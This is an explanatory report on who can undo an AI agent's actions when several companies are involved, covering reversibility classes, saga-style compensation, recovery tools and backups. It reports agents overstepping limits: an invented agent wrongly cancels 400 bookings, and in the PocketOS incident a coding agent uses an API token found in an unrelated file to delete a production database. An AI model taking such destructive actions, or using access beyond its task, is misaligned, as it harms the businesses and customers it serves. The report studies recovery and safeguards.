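# Who can undo an AI agent's actions when several organizations are involved

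## The companies behind one agent, and what it takes to undo its actions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are pieces of software that read or change things in other systems. Unlike a chatbot that explains a refund policy, an agent can issue the refund. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. A language model plans the next step, the software around it turns its text into an action such as a database change or an email, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step.

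Companies use agents to answer customers, process insurance claims and write software, and some of the agents' mistakes are serious. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live production database, and the company PocketOS also lost data to an agent. Whether anyone can reverse such a mistake depends only partly on the agent. Someone must have kept the old data, someone must have the access to restore it, and someone must be willing or required to do the work, and these are often different companies.

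### Five kinds of party

The *model provider* makes and serves the AI model. The *agent vendor* sells the product or platform that turns the model into an agent. One company can do both, but many vendors build on somebody else's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The *deploying organization* uses the agent and gives it access to the organization's accounts and data. A *system provider* is the cloud or software company that holds the records the agent changes. A *counterparty* is any outside person or organization that receives the agent's payment, order or message.

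*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the technical roles in much the same way. It treats the agent as a coordinating wrapper, the language model as an external provider's service and the tools as independent software services. The model only recommends an action. The agent's side is responsible for accepting the recommendation and activating the tool, and the tool's side for allowing the access. Because software cannot be held accountable, these responsibilities fall in practice to the companies that run and configure each piece.

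The European Union's AI Act divides the chain differently, into model providers, AI system providers and deployers, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*. The Act's "AI system provider" is roughly the agent vendor in this report, not the company that holds the records. Third-party companies that supply an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's core roles, and the Act leaves dealings with them mainly to contracts. A firm that hosts a database and lets agents connect to it would often be in that position, even though it may also hold the backups. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain of developer, one or more deployers and user, and concludes that no single entity controls the whole chain.

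The following case is invented. A car-rental firm uses a customer-support agent from a vendor, and the agent runs on another company's model. The firm has given the agent access to its email, its account with a payment company, and its customer database, which a software company hosts. One Friday the firm closes one branch for repairs, and a manager asks the agent to cancel that weekend's bookings there. The agent instead cancels 400 valid bookings at the other branches, refunds them through the payment company, and emails the customers to tell them. Nobody has broken in, every tool call succeeds, and the agent uses only the access the firm gave it.

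| Party | What it does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Makes and serves the AI model | The company whose model the agent runs on |
| Agent vendor | Sells the product that turns the model into an agent | The seller of the support agent |
| Deploying organization | Puts the agent to work and gives it access | The car-rental firm |
| System provider | Holds the records the agent changes | The host of the customer database |
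| Counterparty | Receives the agent's payment, order or message | The customers, and the payment company |

The payment company doesn't fit neatly into one role in the table. It keeps a record of each refund, much as a system provider would, but it also receives the agent's order and sends money on towards the customers' banks. The roles describe what a company does in one transaction, and a company can have two of them at once.

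### The steps of a correction

Undoing the cancellations takes at least six steps: noticing the error, stopping the agent, finding a copy of the earlier state, restoring it, compensating the people the error hurt, and reconciling the restored state with whatever has changed since.

In the rental case, the customers may well notice the problem first, because they get the emails, but they are badly placed to diagnose it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a customer or coworker may know only that a record moved, with no sign that an agent moved it. The firm's own logs may not help much either, since they show 400 permitted cancellations. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a similar example. Several agents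 share a task such as approving payments, something goes wrong, and fragmented logs make it hard to find the decision that caused it.

Stopping the agent keeps the count at 400 but repairs nothing, and it can complicate the repair. If the firm stops the agent halfway through its list, some customers will have lost a booking without receiving a refund, and others will have the refund but no email. The firm then has to work out what happened to each customer before it can start the repair.

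The next step is to find the old data. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give a full record of the prior state as their first condition for exact restoration. A log entry may contain the whole booking, with its dates, price and class of car, or it may show only that the booking was cancelled. Their second condition is that the party doing the restoring can already write the old state back without another person's intervention. If the database host has a perfect copy of the bookings but the rental firm must open a support ticket to have the host write it back, the copy satisfies the first condition but the firm does not meet the second.

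*Restoring* a record means putting it back as it was. Restoring will not be enough here because the customers have read their emails, which breaks Waghmare and Sufi's third condition, that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The firm can reinstate a booking in the database, but the customer will still believe that there is no car. The remaining option is to *compensate*, which means making up for the action with a second one, such as a corrected email, a new charge that the customer agrees to, or a car from a competitor at the firm's expense. Shi and DiFranzo make the same distinction for cancelled reservations and issued refunds, and add that one system may support undo while another has already sent a message. From here on, *undo* covers both restoring and compensating, but not stopping the agent, which is an earlier and separate step.

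People tend to forget reconciliation, and skipping it can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files. They made an agent-style edit, added a later edit by a second writer, and tried several ways of undoing the first. Restoring the whole saved file erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A three-way merge, which uses the saved original to separate the agent's change from the later one, removed only the agent's edit in the four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the procedure left the file as it was for a person to resolve. The files were artificial and the edits were made one after another, so the trials can't be used to estimate how often recovery would work in a real company. They do show that returning a system to exactly how it looked before the agent acted can destroy good data.

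Suppose the rental firm notices the cancellations on Saturday. By then its branches have rented some of the freed cars to walk-in customers, and restoring Thursday night's database would erase those rentals and double-book the cars. A more careful method is to reverse each cancellation only if its record hasn't changed since the agent edited it. Waghmare and Sufi tried a conditional update of this kind on a test database, and it restored the old value only when nobody had changed the row since. This would not fully protect the firm, because a cancelled booking may be unchanged while the car has gone out under a new booking in a different row. Someone therefore has to check the cars as well as the bookings before writing anything back. The firm needs to plan for reconciliation first, even though it is the last item in the list.

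Public documents about agent systems rarely give a clear description of recovery. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 such documents, 46 of them research papers. They found clear descriptions of the agent's tools in 40, of monitoring or records of its actions in 37, and of recovery in 2. They did not count retrying a failed task as recovery. One person did most of the classification, the sample was hand-picked, and a company can have good recovery procedures without publishing them. The counts are therefore weak evidence of what builders have built, though they are decent evidence of what builders write down. A firm choosing a vendor often has only the vendor's documents to go on.

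### The power to act and the duty to act

A party has the *power* to take a step if it has both the technical means and the permission to use them. It has the *duty* if a law, contract or other binding commitment requires it to take the step. A party can easily have one without the other, and this causes most of the difficulty in correcting an agent's mistakes across several companies.

Suppose the database host keeps nightly copies and its engineers could restore the 400 bookings in an hour, but it has not promised its customers this service. It then has the power to restore the bookings but no duty to do so. The rental firm owes people their cars, but it lacks the power to fully meet that duty if it cannot open the host's backups or take back a completed refund from a customer's bank account. The model provider might be able to stop the agent by refusing to serve the model, yet have no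 way of reading a booking. It is therefore more useful to ask what each company can do at each step than whether it can fix the problem in general.

Gardhouse and colleagues find this mismatch in regulation. They note that software providers in the United States pushed risk management onto end users, and warn that this can fail when responsibility is "decoupled from practical control". The AI Act helps somewhat by spreading obligations along the chain, but a deployer may still have to manage an agent's risks without timely information from companies further up, or without the technical means to monitor and override the agent. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators argue responsibility should lie with the deployer and not the model vendor, while practitioners say deployers have trouble keeping human oversight of every agent. Some practitioners fear that no clear human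 owner will be there to hit the "kill switch".

There is still a decent case for putting the duty on the deploying organization. It chose to use the agent and decided what the agent could access. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that the people using a system also understand best what will happen if it fails, although they may not know about limitations that someone further up the chain has already found. And a harmed customer would have one organization to contact, which helps someone standing at a closed rental desk. But the duty doesn't give the deploying organization access to anyone else's backups. Even if the rental firm is liable, the bookings stay cancelled until a party with the power to restore them does so.

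Official advice mostly concerns who is responsible. Under Singapore's framework for agentic AI, as summarized in the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, organizations should allocate clear responsibilities inside and outside the organization and clarify how they share risk with external parties such as model developers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. They also recommend developing and testing procedures to detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent. The advice about procedures may be more useful for undoing an agent's actions, even though it is meant for attacks and the rental firm's agent simply made a mistake. A written policy can make someone responsible for restoring bookings without anyone checking whether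 that person is able to, which a rehearsal would reveal in an afternoon.

### Who governs the agents

This section has so far considered one agent, but other companies and their customers use agents too. When agents interact, it matters whether anyone can set rules for all of them. In a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

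Under *singular governance*, one organization governs every agent in the system. Under *federated governance*, several organizations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept a common set of rules, which they may negotiate among themselves or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority, and distrust is the sensible default.

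Although the invented case involves many companies, it belongs to the first setting because the classification depends on who governs the agents, and there is only one agent. Reid and colleagues say that an agent run by an outside vendor still falls under singular governance, because the organization and its vendor are jointly deploying it. Small changes would put the case in a different setting. If the firm rented its cars through a travel marketplace where sellers' and buyers' agents trade under the marketplace's terms, the setting would be federated, and those terms might include a cancellation period or a dispute process. If a customer's personal agent wrote in from the public web, read the cancellation email and immediately booked a car elsewhere, the firm would be dealing with an agent that it does not govern and perhaps cannot identify. This could happen even if the firm had not planned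 for it, and Reid and colleagues caution that organizations may wrongly place a system in the first setting because they assume a human is on the other side. The further a deployment moves from singular governance, the fewer controls the deploying organization can operate alone, and some risks fall to no existing actor.

Undoing an agent's actions is harder than it seems even in the first setting, where one organization governs every agent. Reid and colleagues introduce "cross-boundary irreversibility" only with the second setting. Once an agent has committed to something across an organizational boundary, the organization it acted for cannot reverse the commitment alone. It has to rely on cooperation, contractual disputes or the courts, all of which move at human speed. Reid and colleagues reasonably start there because their subject is agents dealing with other agents. But the rental firm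 has the same problem with a single agent and a payment account. Although it governs every agent in its system, it cannot reverse the refunds alone because they are already on their way to other people's banks.

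## When an agent's action can be reversed

Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse it and how long ago the agent acted. Suppose an agent cancels a booking with a rental firm. Soon after, an engineer at the company that hosts the firm's database might be able to restore the booking in a minute, while the firm's own staff might have to open a ticket and wait for that engineer. A week later, the host may have deleted its copy of the booking, and then nobody can restore it.

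Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, an actor who can write it back unaided, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The second depends on who is trying to reverse the change. The other two can fail while a firm waits, because copies expire and outsiders become more likely to read the change or rely on it.

### Five classes of action

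Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4, so that a company can decide in advance what an agent may do alone. The last column applies the classes to the invented rental firm.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Looking up a booking |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions for exact restoration hold | Act, then notify someone | Editing an internal note after saving the old text |
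| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget | Ordering a van from a supplier with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Changing a booking that only the host's staff can write back |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Emailing 400 customers |

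Each class applies to a particular actor and assumes the call works as intended. The same change to a booking can be R1 for the database host and R3 for the rental firm. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class. A call that nobody has classified counts as R4.

Sending an email is harder to classify than the table suggests. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes and count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible, because nobody can make the reader forget it. Either classification could fit the rental firm's email, depending on whether the customer reads the correction in time to get the car or has already booked elsewhere. Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if the outcome is acceptable under the user's revised instructions. Here the user is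 the rental firm, and the customer may disagree about what is acceptable.

Zhai and colleagues add that a better planner or a more capable model cannot make an agent's past actions easier to undo. Only different tools can, such as a booking service with a cancel function or a workflow that leaves the irreversible step until last. The rental firm could have held the cancellation emails for an hour with almost no downside, and the outsiders would not have been involved during that time.

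Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents find and call tools. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 (5.8%) in R1, 18 (3.4%) in R2, 39 (7.3%) in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. Most of the tools only read, but over half of the 203 that do more are in R4. Waghmare and Sufi made these draft judgments with AI help, so the labels describe what the tools look like on paper, not how often companies fail to recover.

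MCP already lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data or might destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated those hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison, and the results differed from their own draft labels for 118. All 13 tools labeled R2 ("compensable") were bound to differ, because no combination of hints translates into that class. The most worrying mismatches for a firm that relies on hints are the 20 where the hints would let an agent act without approval and the draft labels would not. For 41 tools, the hints were stricter than the labels.

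The labels are also shaky. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them and agreed with 75. For 139 of the ratings, the reviewer approved an AI's proposals in batches, so the review is not an independent check. Still, the changes mostly went in one direction, with 67 ratings higher than the draft and only 6 lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, and after the review only 2 tools had that label.

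Disagreement can arise when a tool changes a record and also notifies someone as a side effect, as in the rental case. Under the specification, the rating depends only on whether the actor can recover the record, so a cancellation tool that automatically emails the customer could count as R1. A reviewer who takes the email into account would choose R4, and the rental firm would probably agree, because 400 of its customers think they have no car.

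### How often agents take irreversible actions

A company can give an agent many dangerous tools that the agent rarely uses, so the share of tools in R4 is a poor guide to the share of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best available figure for actions. Only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer.

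The figure is low partly because Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, which gives more weight to tasks that involve many calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times in one task. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call separately and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. It also had little information about the systems that customers had built around the agent, where any backup would be.

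Companies therefore cannot necessarily reverse the other 99.2%. Many of those actions may have changed nothing, and some may be reversible only by a company that has not promised to help. Even 0.8% is a lot of actions at scale, about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

Even if irreversible actions are rare, Waghmare and Sufi's results suggest that requiring approval for every action that isn't restorable would be tiresome. In 1,209 harmless runs that other researchers had recorded with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their rule would have stopped to ask a person 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. A cruder rule that asks before every change would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. They did catch more of the actions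 that followed an attack on the agent, all 29 compared with 18 under the cruder rule, but only because they treated reading the web as a possible leak.

### What undo commands do in practice

A tool's undo command may not safely reverse an agent's action. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the whole saved file erased a second writer's later work. Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit preserved the later work every time, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. When the test made it impossible to save a copy first, the system did not apply the agent's edit, which seems the right default for any firm that relies on having a copy.

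In their tests with Git, the program that most developers use to track versions of code, the usual command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) worked when the agent's commit was the latest. If a colleague had since added another commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's, so a user who didn't check which commit was latest would undo the wrong person's work. The colleague's file remained on disk.

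Many databases have a rollback command, but it only cancels changes that the database has not yet made final. In the tests on SQLite, a small database program, the agent's tool made its update final before returning, so a later rollback could not undo it. The conditional update described earlier did work, but it needed a copy of the old value, which the researchers had saved beforehand.

Even closing a browser tab is only sometimes reversible, depending on the browser and the type of text editor. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor.

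The tests used cases chosen because they were likely to be revealing, so they can't show how often undo commands fail. They also left out copies that expire and accounts that lose access, both of which matter a great deal between companies.

### The deadline

The *retention window* is the time for which a deleted or overwritten record remains recoverable. It starts when the agent makes the change, so some of it has usually gone before anyone knows about the problem. Recovery from a copy is possible only if

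time to notice + time to reach whoever holds the copy + time to get approval ≤ retention window

Suppose the rental agent deletes the bookings outright at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the database host keeps a copy of deleted records for 48 hours. The firm notices 30 hours later, at midnight on Saturday night. It needs another 12 hours, until noon on Sunday, to reach an engineer at the host who can open the copy. The host wants written approval from someone authorized to speak for the account. The firm takes 8 hours to find that person, until 8 p.m. on Sunday, which is 50 hours after the deletion and 2 hours after the copy expired.

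Cutting two hours anywhere in the process would have saved the bookings. Approval is probably the easiest step to shorten, because the firm can give a standing approval in advance, which reduces the total to 42 hours. Noticing the deletion takes the longest and is the hardest step to control, since the firm doesn't know that it should be looking. If the staff had found out at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours after the deletion, the host could not have restored the bookings however fast it worked.

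The condition is a little optimistic because it leaves out the time the restore takes, which matters if the host must finish before the copy expires. It also treats each delay as fixed. A firm that needs 40 hours on average can still miss a 48-hour window when a weekend slows it down, so it should base the calculation on its slow cases. Actual windows depend on the provider and the kind of record. Stopping the agent can also lengthen the delay if the firm cancels the only credential that could have written the bookings back.

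A record can also be restored too late to be useful. The agent deleted bookings for that same weekend, and a customer due to collect a car on Saturday gains nothing from a booking restored on Sunday evening. To help that customer, the booking had to be restored before the pick-up time, regardless of the host's retention window.

### Several systems at once

An agent's task often touches several systems, and each may have a different copy, holder and window. Suppose the agent has changed records in five systems and the firm has a 95% chance of recovering each. If these chances are independent, the chance of recovering all five is

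0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Nearly one incident in four would leave at least one system unrecovered. To have a 95% chance of recovering every system, the firm would need about a 99% chance of recovering each one.

The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a firm that notices late is late for every system. The chance of recovering all five can't be higher than 0.95, the chance for any one of them. It also can't be lower than 0.75, because with a 5% chance of failure for each system, the chance that at least one fails is at most 25%. The 0.77 that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case. If failures tend to happen together, the firm will recover all five systems more often, but when it fails it will tend to lose more of them at once.

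Recovering only four systems out of five can create new problems. If the rental firm reinstates a booking but cannot collect the refunded money again, the customer gets a free car, and if it collects the money but cannot reinstate the booking, the customer pays for nothing. The firm needs a way to ensure that all parts of a correction take effect together.

### Sagas

Database researchers worked on this problem long before there were AI agents. A database *transaction* is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. This works well when the changes take a fraction of a second. But some transactions last for hours or days, perhaps because they include a long calculation or wait for a person to type something, and these can hold up many shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called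 a *saga*, and pairing each step with a compensating step that can make up for it.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a trip. As a saga, it would run like this:

1. The agent books a flight. The paired compensation is to cancel the flight.
2. The agent books a hotel. The paired compensation is to cancel the hotel.
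3. The agent tries to book a car, and the booking fails.
4. The software cancels the hotel.
5. The software cancels the flight.

More generally, a saga has steps T1 to Tn and compensations C1 to Cn. Either all the steps succeed, or the software completes the steps up to some Tk and then runs the compensations from Ck back to C1. The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If the hotel gave a special rate to passengers on that flight, the software should undo the hotel booking before the flight booking.

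Other people can see each step of a saga as soon as it finishes. While the agent is still looking for a car, the hotel has already taken the room off sale and may have turned away another guest. Cancelling the room does not bring that guest back. Sagas can therefore provide only compensation, which *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes as ranging from traditional undo to special-purpose actions for one application. Whoever writes those actions decides, in effect, what the hotel or the customer will have to put up with.

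A saga would not have undone the rental agent's actions automatically. The software starts to compensate when a step fails, and every step in the agent's 400 jobs succeeded. The list of paired actions would still have been useful, because a person could have started the compensations by hand on Saturday if the log was complete and the tools still accepted the calls.

### Recovery software for agents

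Sagas suit programs whose steps a developer writes in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so somebody or something has to work out the compensations along the way.

*SagaLLM*, which Chang and Geng published in 2025, tries to restore the earlier situation by planning ahead. According to Perera and colleagues, a language model writes a plan for the whole task, a person checks it, and the model turns it into code with a compensation for every operation. The code keeps the compensations in a stack and runs them from last to first if a step fails. When events depart from the plan, SagaLLM makes a new one.

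RAC, the system that Perera and colleagues built, works from a log instead. It records every tool call before and after the call runs. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse and runs the compensating tool for each completed call, filling in details such as the confirmation number from the earlier results. It then tells the agent what has happened so that the agent doesn't, for example, charge a change fee for a change that RAC has just reversed. RAC can also start a rollback when a user-written check detects a semantic error. If someone had written a check for cancelling bookings at the wrong branch, it might have caught the rental agent's mistake.

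RAC needs to identify which tool compensates for which. A developer can declare the pairs when setting up the agent, or a tool's maker can add a label that names the compensating tool. The label can only name a tool on the same MCP server. This works for an airline that offers both "book flight" and "cancel flight", but it would not cover the rental firm's most useful compensation, a car from a competitor, because the competitor's tools would be on another server. If there are no declared pairs, RAC uses a language model to find them, as it did in most of the tests.

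If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it is dangerous for an agent that sends emails. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat unclassified calls as irreversible, which is the better default when a mistake would affect another company.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and two ordinary agents, one of which was told to recover from failures. On the customer-service tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks. SagaLLM did about as well, with 97%, 98% and 100%. Handing the case to a person without leaving side effects also counted as success, though it is not recovery, even if it is sensible.

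The difference was larger on three harder tasks with failures the instructions did not mention. The table gives the number of successes in three attempts, first with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
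| Cancel two flight bookings after a third one fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight task is the most direct test of undoing, and no system completed it with the stronger model. Three attempts are too few to conclude much from that, and better models have come out since. The comparison with SagaLLM also needs some caution, because Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to run, received no reply from SagaLLM's authors, and used a version they had repaired themselves. In an extra test without limits on tokens or rounds of planning, this version got stuck in a replanning loop and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. If those had been real refunds and cancellations, they would have done far more damage than the original failure.

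*STRATUS*, by Chen and colleagues (2026), uses a different trigger for reversing actions. According to *POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), *STRATUS* splits the work of mitigating a fault into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate "undo agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken, and the system keeps or reverses each transaction based on a score for the severity of the situation. In principle, this could catch an action that succeeds technically but makes matters worse, which a plain saga would miss. That would depend on what the score measured. A score based on server errors would not have changed when the rental agent cancelled 400 bookings.

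Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. An expert first writes down, for each tool that changes something, whether another tool reverses it, whether that works only under certain conditions, and what is lost in the reversal. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these notes for a sequence of steps that would undo it and checks those steps against the current state of the database. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores the expert's confidence weight *w*, a compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), and anything irreversible scores 0. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the lowest-scoring step is below 0.80.

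A cancellation with a confidence weight of 0.95 scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 if the expert sets the loss at 0.1, and the action goes ahead. If the expert sets the loss at 0.2, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks it. Because POLAR uses the lowest score, five steps that each score 0.95 also score 0.95 together. POLAR can do this because the scores are not probabilities, so the combined score is not the chance that all five steps will work. If each step independently had a 0.95 chance of working, that chance would be 0.77.

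Kang and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of customer-service task, and POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped weaker models most on airline tasks, where four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often did worse with it. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell by more than half, from 0.455 to 0.213, which is a large enough drop to matter to a shop. The task score does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so some of the loss may have been worth it.

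All these systems undo what the agent did in the world. Restoring the agent itself to an earlier checkpoint does not, and it can make things worse. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes research on agents that resume from a checkpoint and write slightly different requests the second time. The outside system takes these for new requests and may carry out the same payment twice. If the rental firm reset its agent to Friday morning and let it continue, some customers might receive two refunds. The firm would have to keep a separate record of the outside effects so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

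### Tests across company boundaries

Little research addresses recovery, even when only one company is involved. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 is approximate, because two people who classified a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either of them had marked as having rollback. The survey was also selective, but the researchers deliberately searched for work on rollback and related subjects, which should have raised the number. Shi and DiFranzo similarly found clear descriptions of recovery in 2 of 63 documents.

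Some of the 27 works correct a fact in the agent's own memory, some compensate for a half-finished task, and some try to reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues judge this last kind, which the rental firm needs, to be rarer than the total suggests. They found no work among the 435 that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone bad, or what it cost.

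None of the experiments described here tested recovery across companies. Waghmare and Sufi restored files and databases on local machines, and Zhai and colleagues used simulated tools. Perera and colleagues wrote the tools for one of their two benchmarks, so the same test program contained the functions for making and cancelling a booking. τ²-bench comes a little closer because some of its tasks require both the customer and the agent to act, but in Kang and colleagues' tests another language model played the customer.

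Ding and colleagues know of no benchmark that tests cases where an agent acts on borrowed authority, the authority lapses, and someone then has to reverse the effect. These cases are close to the problem between companies, but a company boundary adds difficulties. A cancel function in a test program responds at once, while another company may take 12 hours to answer, ask who authorized the request, or refuse to help.

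A first test would not be hard to build. Researchers could take the flight task from Perera and colleagues and give each booking to a separately run airline. One airline could accept cancellations only from a named person, and another could reply after a day, with a retention window of 48 hours. The researchers could then count how many bookings the agent and its owners had cancelled by the time the window closed, and how many later bookings by other customers they had damaged in the process.

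## Backups: who keeps copies and who can restore them

Several businesses have had to try to recover live data across company boundaries. In most cases somebody held a usable copy, but the business that needed it often didn't know it existed.

### Four kinds of copy

A service can keep the earlier state of a record in at least four ways. *Version history* is the set of older versions the service saves when someone changes a file or record, as many document editors do. *Soft delete* means that deleting data only hides it at first, and the service erases it later, like the trash folder in an email account. A *customer-run backup* is a copy the customer makes or schedules, with the same provider or somewhere else. A *disaster backup* is a copy the provider makes for its own purposes, in case a disk fails or a data center burns down.

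The details vary between services, but the usual arrangement is this:

| Kind of copy | Who can see it | Who can restore from it | What deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Anyone who can edit the record | The same people | Age, a cap on the number of versions, or in some services deletion of the record itself |
| Soft delete | The owner or an administrator | The same people, until the retention window closes | The end of the window, or a command to delete permanently |
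| Customer-run backup | The customer | The customer | The customer's schedule, anyone with the customer's credentials, and sometimes deletion of the original |
| Disaster backup | The provider's staff | The provider's staff | The provider's schedule |

An agent uses the customer's credentials, so it may be able to delete any copy that the customer can delete. Usually neither the agent nor the customer can directly access the disaster backup, so the customer has to ask for it.

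The best way to recover also depends on the kind of mistake. Soft delete would not help the hypothetical rental firm, because its agent marked the bookings as cancelled rather than deleting them. Version history would work well if the booking system kept it for each booking. A backup would contain the old bookings along with the rest of the database, and someone would have to pick out the 400 that the agent changed.

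### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, and runs it on servers from Railway, a cloud company. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using. The founder described the deletion a day later, before anyone had recovered the data (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

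The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway *volume*, a virtual disk. This required an API token, a kind of password for programs, which it found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request, which deleted the volume with the production database in nine seconds.

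Railway already had a safeguard for volumes deleted in its web dashboard. It waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the customer could undo the deletion in that time. The programming interface (API), which other software uses, carried out the same deletion immediately and offered no undo, according to Railway's account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Abdelwahab notes that agents tend to work through APIs, so the safeguard was unlikely to cover their deletions.

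The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane could not find them, and according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. His newest other copy was three months old. Restoring it got the rental companies running again, but without the last three months of reservations and new customers. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Outsiders' records make an agent's action harder to undo, but here they were also the best evidence of what the database had contained. Stripe was also still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

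Crane noticed the deletion almost at once and within ten minutes had written publicly on X to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and to Abdelwahab. He quotes a reply from Cooper, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He and Cooper then got in touch directly on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Both men confirmed this to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

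PocketOS took ten minutes to notice the loss and raise the alarm, and Railway took 30 minutes to restore the data, yet the business went about two days without it. Nearly all of that time passed between the first message and someone who could open the backup taking up the case. A published way to reach the right engineer on a Friday evening might have prevented the weekend-long wait, while a faster restore would hardly have helped.

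The two accounts agree about the request and the lack of an undo, but they differ about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data and that they disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up its own. Crane's conclusion was wrong but reasonable, because he had only the dashboard and the documentation to go on. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the engineers used, but PocketOS could not have reached it, whichever it was.

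Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the interface didn't make the choice obvious. The 30 hours of waiting, the part of Crane's complaint that matters most for recovery, is not in Abdelwahab's account.

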